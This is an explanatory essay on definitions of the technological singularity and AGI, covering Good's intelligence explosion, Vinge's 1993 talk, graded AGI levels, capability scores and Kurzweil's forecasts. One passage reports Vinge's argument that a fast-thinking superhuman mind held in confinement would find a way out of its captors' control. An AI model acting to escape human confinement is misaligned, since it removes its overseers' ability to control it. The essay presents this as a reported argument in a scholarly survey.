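# Defining the technological singularity by the birth of AI: the objections, and the definitions of transformative AI used instead

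## What "the singularity" has meant, and what makes a forecast testable

The technological singularity is a hypothesised break in human history caused by technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI). Authors differ on what the break consists of. One common type of definition ties it to the creation of a new kind of machine, placing the singularity at or after the time when AI surpasses human intelligence. For example, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the definition "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" from the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of a futurist book, opens by defining the singularity as the anticipated creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

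AGI has no agreed definition either. Roughly, it is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but authors differ on which tasks and which humans they mean. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks, and add that they have nothing very precise in mind. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

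"The birth of AI" can mean AI that matches people or AI that surpasses them, and the Transpolitica chapter defines the singularity both ways. It opens with a line about AGI, then gives a fuller definition with four parts: a discontinuity without precedent in history, a trigger (AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans"), a duration of perhaps a decade at most, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. A machine that equalled people at most tasks and beat them at few would satisfy the opening line but not the fuller definition.

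Critics object that definitions of this type specify no observable event, no length of time and no way to tell whether a forecast came true. The objection became more pressing in 2026, when the heads of several technology companies declared that the singularity had begun.

### Von Neumann's remark

The term "singularity" was applied to technological progress before it was linked with AI. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it was making to human life. These gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam's account is a one-sentence paraphrase that does not mention intelligent machines. It gives no date for the conversation, which took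 place before von Neumann died in February 1957.

*Can we survive technology?*, an essay from two years before his death, gives a better idea of what von Neumann had in mind. Von Neumann (1955) wrote that technological evolution was still accelerating and that its consequences tended to increase instability. He reasoned that human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly allowed people to do things on a larger scale in the same time, which takes more room on a finite Earth. The essay covers nuclear energy, automation, communications and climate control. It discusses computers under automation, as machines for calculation, accounting and industrial control.

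Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who later popularised the word, read the remark the same way. He wrote in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not of a superhuman intellect. The claim that accelerating technology will end familiar human affairs is therefore separate from the claim that a machine will surpass human intelligence, and either could be true without the other.

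### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

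Getting from "beats people at design" to "can design something better than itself" takes an extra premise. The natural one is that people designed the first such machine, so a better designer than people could improve on it. This mostly works, but Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, and advanced computers are built by teams. A machine that outdid every individual engineer might still design less well than a laboratory with several hundred of them.

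How far the sequence runs depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement enables. If *k* is 0.5, a first improvement leads to one more in total (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on) and the process peters out. If *k* is 0.9, it leads to nine more. Above 1, the total grows until physics or a shortage of materials limits it. Good's premises do not specify *k*. They also do not specify how long each round takes, so the "explosion" could last a week or a century.

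Later writers developed a vocabulary from this argument. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own more capable successors. An intelligence explosion is this process speeding up. Takeoff is the move from one stated level of AI capability or economic effect to a much higher one, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. Sandberg notes that takeoff could be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing together. Its timescale could range from that of computers to that of history.

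Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by what AI has to improve for progress to keep accelerating: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. The software feedback loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. People who tracked only factory construction could therefore miss a software explosion for quite a while.

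### Three schools, and what each would expect to see

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, complained about this in an essay for the institute (2007) and sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. These contradictions matter for testing because they amount to different expectations about the evidence.

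The accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. If this is right, new data should stay close to the curve fitted to earlier data, both before and after AI passes human level. A plateau or a sudden jump would count against the claim.

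An exponential curve has an awkward property for anyone who wants to find a singularity on it. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge *X*:

dX/dt = g · X^φ

Here *g* is a positive constant and φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time and no point on the curve is special. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge goes to infinity at a finite date. With φ equal to 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes 20 years, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Few if any authors believe in literally infinite progress, and Sandberg treats such a date as a sign that the model will stop applying and some other process will take over. Still, the curve itself gives a date when φ is greater than 1. With an exponential, the forecaster has to bring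 in a threshold from outside, such as an estimate of the computing power of the human brain, and the date is only as reliable as that threshold.

The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Yudkowsky names Vinge as an example of an advocate. The school's core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that this will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because one would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Good had made a similar point in passing when he asked who he was to guess what principles ultraintelligent designers would devise.

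It is less clear what we should expect to observe here. Perhaps the best candidate is a collapse in forecasting. People with good records would do no better than chance on a wide range of questions, starting at about the time the new minds arrived. But the strong claim probably goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose moves nobody could predict without playing at its level. But a spectator who could not predict a single move could still have made a good guess at who would win. The Transpolitica chapter contains a similar defence, with a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger. Everybody can predict that the result will be devastating, even though nobody can say when the bomb will go off.

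The intelligence explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Its core claim is the feedback loop. Its strong claim is in effect that *k* is greater than 1, so that progress moves from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors and rapidly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits. On this view, progress should rise above its earlier trend. Major advances should come closer together, with AI systems rather than a growing human workforce doing the work between them.

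Suppose everyone agreed on the day AI surpassed human intelligence. Believers in smooth curves would expect the charts to show nothing unusual the following year, believers in an intelligence explosion would expect a sharp bend, and believers in an event horizon would make no prediction. Yudkowsky points out in his MIRI essay that extending the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the explosion and event horizon views. The bare definition is compatible with all three views, so confirming that AI had met it would not resolve their main disagreement.

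Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature, though he thought that three groupings much like Yudkowsky's three schools dominated. Some of the nine conflict. In one, the singularity is the moment when change stops accelerating and begins to slow down. Sandberg also found confusion over whether the word refers to a point in time, a process or a long historical trend. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) did not resolve this in their later collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, which describes "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation. If the singularity is a phase, a forecaster who gives a date for it may mean its beginning or its end.

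### What a testable forecast needs

A forecast can be proved wrong only if the forecaster specifies five things in advance: an event, a measure that would detect it, a threshold on that measure, a date, and someone to judge. Forecasting sites list these next to each question and call them resolution criteria. Some old predictions about accelerating technology lack one or more of them, so they can't be proved wrong.

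In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams forecast that by 2025, if not sooner, technology would be advancing so fast that its curve would look like "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini recount that he began with the doubling rate of coal extraction and eventually extended his law to thought itself. The date has passed, and the forecast failed for coal, because extraction is still finite. It is hard to know what anyone would have measured to test the forecast about thought.

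Von Neumann's 1955 essay contains two more examples. He expected that between then and 1980 the crisis of technology would probably develop "far beyond all earlier patterns". That forecast has a firm date but nothing to measure. He also suggested that "a few decades hence energy may be free", like the unmetered air. This forecast has a measure (the price) and a threshold (zero), but only a loose date and a "may". People still pay for energy seventy years later, so most judges would call it a miss, though a defender could still point to the "may". His private fears were easier to score. After the Second World War he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and his friend Ulam wrote a year after von Neumann's death that this had proved wrong.

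Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This forecast was easy to judge in 2000 because his definition required a machine to far surpass every person at everything, and no machine did. But one miss does not refute a probability of slightly over a half. To test a forecaster's probabilities, one has to collect many forecasts and compare the probabilities with how often the events happen.

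Adding a probability also doesn't make a forecast about a vague event testable. The Transpolitica chapter favours a statistical estimate over a single date for the singularity, which is sensible given the uncertainty. But if two honest observers could not agree on whether the event had occurred, giving it a 40% chance is no easier to check than flatly asserting that it will happen. A forecast about the bomb in the chapter's analogy can be checked because everyone would recognise the explosion.

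The definition by the birth of AI does badly by this standard. "Surpasses human intelligence" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, and machines overtake people at different tasks at different times. In the 1960s Good already credited machines with an advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people with an advantage in imagination. Machines have overtaken people at more tasks since then, so a forecaster can choose almost any date by choosing the task. The phrase "at or after" makes the forecast even harder to test because it sets no deadline. If the great change has not come ten years after the machine, a believer can still say it is coming.

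A reader in 2031 could argue indefinitely about the forecast "Machines will soon design better machines, and humanity will be left behind." A more testable version is "By 31 December 2030, an AI system will have produced a successor that scores at least ten points higher than the original system on a test fixed today. No person will have written code, chosen experiments or corrected results, and an auditor named today will have confirmed all of this." That forecast would be true or false, though people might still dispute what counts as correcting a result.

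The second sentence is more precise because it covers much less. It describes a single turn of Good's loop, which is consistent with a *k* well below 1. To test for an explosion, the forecaster would also have to give dates for the second and third successors and say how much shorter each interval should be.

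## Vinge's 1993 definition: the creation of greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge gave the best-known version of the birth-of-AI definition in March 1993, in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The text, *Technological Singularity*, goes well beyond the bare definition by giving a cause, a mechanism and a range of dates. It also contains two criteria for the event, one based on the intelligence of the new minds and the other on the failure of people's existing models of the world, and a future could meet one without the other.

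### The forecast

Vinge thought humanity was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Technology would cause it by creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he saw four ways this could happen. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

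Only one of Vinge's four routes is purely a matter of AI. Interfaces and biology would enhance people or join them to machines, and the network would include its users. Vinge called the human-centred approach Intelligence Amplification and thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. A drug that made people superhumanly intelligent would therefore satisfy his definition, even in a world without AI. Later summaries can leave out this possibility. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, attribute to him a definition in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts to improve itself.

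Vinge's argument rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. These minds would also create still more intelligent minds in less time, as in Good's argument. The analogy makes a large speed-up plausible but provides no estimate of its size or timing.

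Vinge believed that the event would come within thirty years, but he recalled Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years. The deadline in "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats the claim. To avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. Fixed years are an improvement because they don't move, but "surprised" could mean a probability of 5% or 25%, and the years are useful only if the event is clearly defined.

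Vinge based his window on the trend in computer hardware and acknowledged how uncertain that was. He described a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence where most participants accepted an estimate of ten to forty years until hardware matched the human brain, or 2002 to 2032, which is nearly the same as his own range. One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, and another thought the gap might be as much as ten. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of three orders of magnitude would take about 15 years, until 2007, which is inside Vinge's window, while closing a gap of ten would take about 50 years, until 2042, well after it.

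Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity was coming, which few advocates of the idea do. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would "wake up", and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

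Vinge expected to see symptoms if the singularity was coming. Automation would take over higher- and higher-level jobs, a shrinking elite would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would soon seem commonplace. Science-fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future, and Vinge expected people in other creative fields to run into it too. Economists can at least measure unemployment, but ordinary automation could also raise it, so a rise would be weak evidence that superhuman minds were near.

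### Two kinds of superhuman mind, and a restatement

Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a person but much faster. He used this idea to argue that confining such a mind would not work. A prisoner locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, one week for the captors is about 19,000 years for the prisoner.

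Strong superhumanity means more than running a human-level mind faster. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life as a dog. He could not say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected the best guesses about the world after the singularity to come from considering such minds.

The distinction makes the event harder to detect. A weakly superhuman mind would score about the same as a person on a test without a time limit, but it would beat everybody on a test with a strict one. Whether it has "greater-than-human intelligence" would depend on how much time the examiner allows.

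Seventeen years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept the same time window but reworded his definition. He wrote that people might fairly soon "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The phrase "or become" still allows for humans becoming superhuman themselves. "Every dimension" sets an explicit and demanding standard, which "greater-than-human intelligence" had left vague. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, barring a catastrophe.

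Vinge also asked whether anyone knew more by 2010 about life after the singularity. He answered no, because the intelligence of the top players would be beyond us, though the period leading up to it seemed easier to analyze. He reported that some enthusiasts for Intelligence Amplification thought that if people themselves keep getting smarter, the singularity might be as understandable and navigable to them as past technological revolutions. That view is in some tension with his answer. If it is right, the singularity would meet his criterion about intelligence but might not meet his criterion about failed models.

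### Which scale, which people, which tasks

People who define the singularity by "the birth of AI" mean the birth of an AI that is good enough, so the definition depends entirely on what counts as good enough. Taken literally, the phrase would date the singularity to the 1950s. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) credits the Dartmouth conference of 1956 with starting the modern field of AI.

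The phrase "surpasses human intelligence" implies a single scale on which machines and humans can be compared. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejected this idea by analogy with evolution. He pointed out that bacteria and cockroaches come from as long an unbroken chain of reproduction as humans do, so no species stands at the top of an evolutionary ladder. He thought that intelligence, similarly, was made up of many types of cognition, each on its own continuum.

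Riemer and Peter apply the same objection to current systems. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that learns continuously by acting in the world and has goals because it must eat, sleep and belong. An AI model has no body or needs, yet it outperforms nearly everybody at drafting a contract or writing code. They therefore say that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute", because people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale.

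Without a single scale for intelligence, whether a machine outranks a person can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 95 on one ability and 20 on another, while a person scores 60 on both. With equal weights, the person wins by 60 to 57.5. If the first ability counts for 60% of the total, the same scores put the machine ahead by 65 to 60.

However, a machine that scored higher on both abilities would rank higher under any weights. So "surpasses" can have a meaning without a single scale of intelligence, and Vinge's 2010 wording, with its "every dimension", mostly avoids the objection. But under that wording, a single remaining weakness can postpone the event indefinitely, and critics can always propose another dimension.

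Whether an AI has greater-than-human intelligence also depends on whether it is compared with the median adult, the best expert or humanity as a whole. Chess shows the difference between the first two. Vinge mentioned in 1993 that programs could already play better than almost all humans, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In Go, even a weak program would beat the median adult, because most adults have never learned the game. Morris and colleagues therefore compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill.

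Published definitions of AGI span this range. One of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require only that it match a well-educated adult, and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. Matching humanity as a whole is a much higher standard than matching any individual, since an AI could be a better scientist than anyone alive and still know less than the world's academics combined.

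The choice of tasks moves the date even further. If surpassing the best humans at any one task is enough, the pocket calculator did so at arithmetic long ago. Computers did so at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. If AI has to surpass people at all tasks, the date has not arrived. In July 2026 Riemer and Peter still described AI as hopeless at some things any child can do. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom says that current AI cannot learn continually, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

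Whether AI surpasses people at "most tasks" depends on how somebody draws up the list. If a list has six written tasks and four physical ones, and AI beats people at only the written ones, it surpasses them at most tasks. If someone divides the same physical work into eight tasks, AI is ahead on only six out of fourteen. Economic definitions have the further difficulty that the list changes as machines make some kinds of work cheap and people move to others.

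Vinge wrote in his essay that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test in existence. By that measure, a human and a machine together had already surpassed human intelligence in 1993. Vinge clearly did not think the singularity had happened, so he cannot have been defining intelligence by written tests.

### When old models fail

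Vinge also described the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", a criterion that doesn't require comparing intelligence. This is perhaps closer to what most people care about, but it is hard to observe.

One difficulty is that models often fail without anyone concluding that a new reality rules. Economists miss recessions, and engineers misjudge new products. An observer would need to say in advance which models count, how badly they must fail and for how long. Vinge specified none of these criteria. His example of the wall that science-fiction writers felt concerns their ability to imagine a distant future, which may reflect the writers' own limits as much as the nature of that future.

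People also revise their models as they go. A forecaster who updates every month might keep a fairly good record through an enormous change by discarding the old model a piece at a time, so that it failed in no single month. And a model's failure becomes apparent only when events contradict it, so observers could identify the moment only afterwards, if at all.

Bostrom similarly said, in a Business Insider interview cited by The Week, that somebody who falls into a large black hole crosses its event horizon without noticing any change, but can never return. The analogy may make the singularity sound better defined than it is. Physicists can calculate where a horizon lies from the black hole's mass, but there is no comparable calculation for the point Vinge describes.

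Vinge thought the precipitating event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it while adjusting some parameters. But he also expected the change to be faster than any technical revolution so far. If he was right about the speed, people would notice the consequences within months and would then no longer need a good definition.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that last possibility. They published *AGI is not a milestone* in AI as Normal Technology in the spring of 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had revived debate over whether AGI already existed. They thought the skeptics' usual reply, that nobody agrees on a definition, missed the point because a momentous event should be obvious whatever anyone calls it.

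They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a proper milestone because an explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and because the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property. No particular level of capability has special significance, and even a very capable system affects the economy only as firms develop products, retrain workers and reorganise themselves. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet.

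In their view, this is why definitions of AGI keep multiplying. People care about AGI because of its presumed effects, but they try to define it by properties of the system, and the link between the two is loose. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the definitions into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- Some concern effects on the world, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These describe the state of the world as much as the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on people.
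- Some concern the system's internals, such as whether it truly understands causes. Researchers have great difficulty observing these.
- The most common kind concerns behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Developers can build systems that beat the tests without being much use outside them.

They conclude that people can meaningfully say whether a system is AGI only in retrospect. The reception of o3 gives this some support. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, then he had seen it, while other observers saw marginal improvements.

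The objection to the definitions is stronger than the claim that nothing sudden will follow. Whatever the future brings, the same system can pass one definition and fail another. The claim that nothing sudden will follow is a forecast, and it relies on AI spreading through the economy at the pace of earlier technologies, which Vinge denied. If superhuman minds could do the product development and reorganisation themselves, the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about the limits on recursive self-improvement and recommend early warning systems for it.

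### The claim that human-level AI is already here

Others think the threshold is usable and that AI has already crossed it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, answer their own question with yes. The four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes how they weigh three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence:

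- At the Turing-test tier, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the San Diego campus found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
- At the expert tier, it performs at gold-medal level in olympiads and solves problems at PhD level in several fields.
- At the superhuman tier, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

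They conclude that leading language models meet the first two and that nobody should demand the third, since hardly any human meets it. Perfection and mastery of every subject are not necessary either, because people lack both, nor is a human-like way of thinking, because the human brain is only one possible design.

They also answer the complaint that the threshold is vague. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as accepting that there is "no 'bright line' test" for general intelligence and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People nevertheless recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite their superhuman arithmetic.

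This reply is sound, but only up to a point. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are. The date of AGI may be similarly vague. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. But if everyone agreed that AGI clearly did not exist in 2015 and clearly did in 2040, a forecast of "by 2015" would be false and one of "by 2040" would be true, however people argued about the years between. Vagueness makes a forecast less precise, but the forecast can still be true or false.

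Ambiguity is a more serious problem, because people who disagree about AGI often have different properties in mind, whereas people who disagree about baldness are all considering hair. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a claim much like Chen's, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family that measures task performance supported the claim. Three did not: one that ranks systems by depth and breadth of capability, one that uses human psychological tests, and one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence about AI replacing workers. He also included a sceptical position on which the question has no yes-or-no answer.

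Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he chose and scored the definitions himself. His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, so some of his verdicts may be out of date, but his main point doesn't depend on those verdicts. He observes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which people and tasks to use, or what access and effort the test allows. More evidence about what the systems can do will not settle those choices.

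The philosophers who commented at Daily Nous raised similar objections to Chen and colleagues. Daniel Story disputed the list of tasks. He noted that Chen and colleagues begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later treat a demand for tasks that involve the body as bias in favour of humans. Tim Maudlin raised a deeper objection, that behaviour cannot be the criterion of intelligence at all. A large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers, and nobody would call it intelligent. He may well be right about intelligence, but his objection matters less for the singularity, because progress would accelerate just the same if a look-up table could design better computers than people can.

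Even if Chen and colleagues are right that AI has reached human level, Vinge's event may not have occurred, because he required intelligence greater than human. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, mention the claim that AGI has arrived and add that large economic effects are yet to come. They place the singularity's threshold later, at AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

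### Graded definitions

Some researchers have tried to repair the threshold by replacing one line with several. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, rate AI on performance and generality. Above Level 0, which means no AI, their levels run as follows:

- Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- Level 2, "Competent", reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
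- Level 3, "Expert", reaches the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", later renamed "Exceptional", reaches the 99th.
- Level 5, "Superhuman", outperforms all humans.

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. "Levels of AGI" put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 as of September 2023, although they already did Level 2 ("Competent") work on short essays and simple code. The paper suggests that Level 2 corresponds best to many earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's definition by economically valuable work is closer to Level 4. The levels are useful because two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may find that they merely have different levels in mind.

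The levels specify which people an AI is compared with and how far ahead of them it must be. "Most cognitive tasks" remains undefined, and the authors say that unambiguous classification will require a standard set of tests. They also treat generality as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism of this by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five degrees of generality based on how many tasks an AI agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. AlphaGo shows why both performance and generality matter. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives it as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI", better than nearly everyone at a single game.

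Hendrycks and colleagues went further towards an actual measurement. They took the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests, and divided cognition into ten components worth 10% each. A total of 100% means AGI. Their scores for two OpenAI models were:

| Component (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
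| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures date from October 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, but the profile still shows why the total can mislead. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so its 57% does not mean that it is roughly half as capable as a person. The paper warns that a system with a total of 90% and no marks for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

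*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the problem up by changing how the scores combine. Its premise is that general intelligence means adequate ability in every domain, so that a high score in one should not fully make up for a very low score in another. It compares models under a range of averages, which a single exponent *p* controls. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the general form of such an average is:

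M(p) = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* equal to 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* make weaknesses reduce the score more. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth has an ordinary average of 91%, but with *p* equal to −1 its score is about 53%. When *p* is zero or below, a zero on any ability makes the overall score zero, as would happen with GPT-5. The choice of *p* depends on how much a gap in one ability ought to matter, which no fact about the system determines, so this is the problem of weights in another form.

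Hendrycks and colleagues explain that the 100% threshold stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered all the dimensions, and that a college degree would not be enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. An AI could therefore match such an adult, and so meet the definition, but still score below the 100% that is supposed to show this. Hendrycks and colleagues also let anyone do the grading and accept that graders may reach different totals, so a forecast in these terms would still need a named judge.

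DeepMind has since started on the missing tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. Researchers would give the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the sample each system beats on each faculty. The paper discusses several possible thresholds, including the median and the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. About one adult in a hundred, or tens of millions of people worldwide, would still outscore a system at the 99th percentile on any given faculty. A stricter threshold is the best score in the sample, though the paper notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

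Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles. In March 2026 they judged existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as learning and attention. Many of the good tests were also public, so models might have seen the answers in training. They want to test whole systems with their tools attached, and concede that a model will then seem more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. Vinge's example of a PhD with a workstation raises the same issue. The schemes also disagree about speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. A weakly superhuman mind's speed would therefore raise its score under the Hendrycks scheme but would not count in its cognitive profile under the Burnell scheme.

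Once somebody finishes the tests, a forecaster could check Vinge's window by predicting that an AI system will reach Level 5 on a fixed list of tasks by the end of 2030. That prediction would cover only his criterion about intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AGI might exist while recursive self-improvement was still far off, or the reverse, so even a perfect score would not show whether progress had begun to accelerate.

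## Kurzweil and Chalmers: how long after human-level AI the singularity comes

The words "at or after" allow any interval between human-level AI and the singularity. Kurzweil's dates put sixteen years between them. The philosopher David Chalmers allows several decades, and Vinge wrote of a month or two, or even a day or two. The interval determines when anyone can say a forecast has failed.

### Kurzweil's two dates

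Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, but he does not regard it as the singularity. In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he calls the arrival of machines that match human intelligence "just the precursor". He places the singularity later, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress.

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He ruled out the early 2030s because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of his book's forecasts by the research group AI Impacts.

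Kurzweil's definition of the singularity is one of the few that contain a number, so its requirements can be roughly calculated. He estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would do the work of a human brain. Ten billion brains would therefore perform 10^26, and the world would meet his criterion in a year when it built computers with a billion times that capacity, or 10^35. If the world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, as he assumed, a thousand dollars would have to buy 10^26 calculations per second. He expected a thousand dollars to buy about a thousand brains' worth, or 10^19, by 2030. The computing power that a dollar buys would therefore have to grow ten-million-fold between 2030 and 2045, doubling about every eight months.

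The actual trend has been slower than in 2005, when Kurzweil described information technologies as doubling in power about every year. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for computing per dollar, and calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Eighteen years of annual doubling would have given about 260,000 times as much. At sixteen months per doubling, a ten-million-fold improvement that began in 2030 would take until 2061. Spending ten times as much would bring that date forward by only four or five years. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that the world has kept on schedule.

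His 2005 criterion also measures only hardware. A civilisation could build 10^35 calculations per second of capacity and have no programs that made good use of it. Kurzweil knew that machines would need the right algorithms too, but his criterion doesn't include them.

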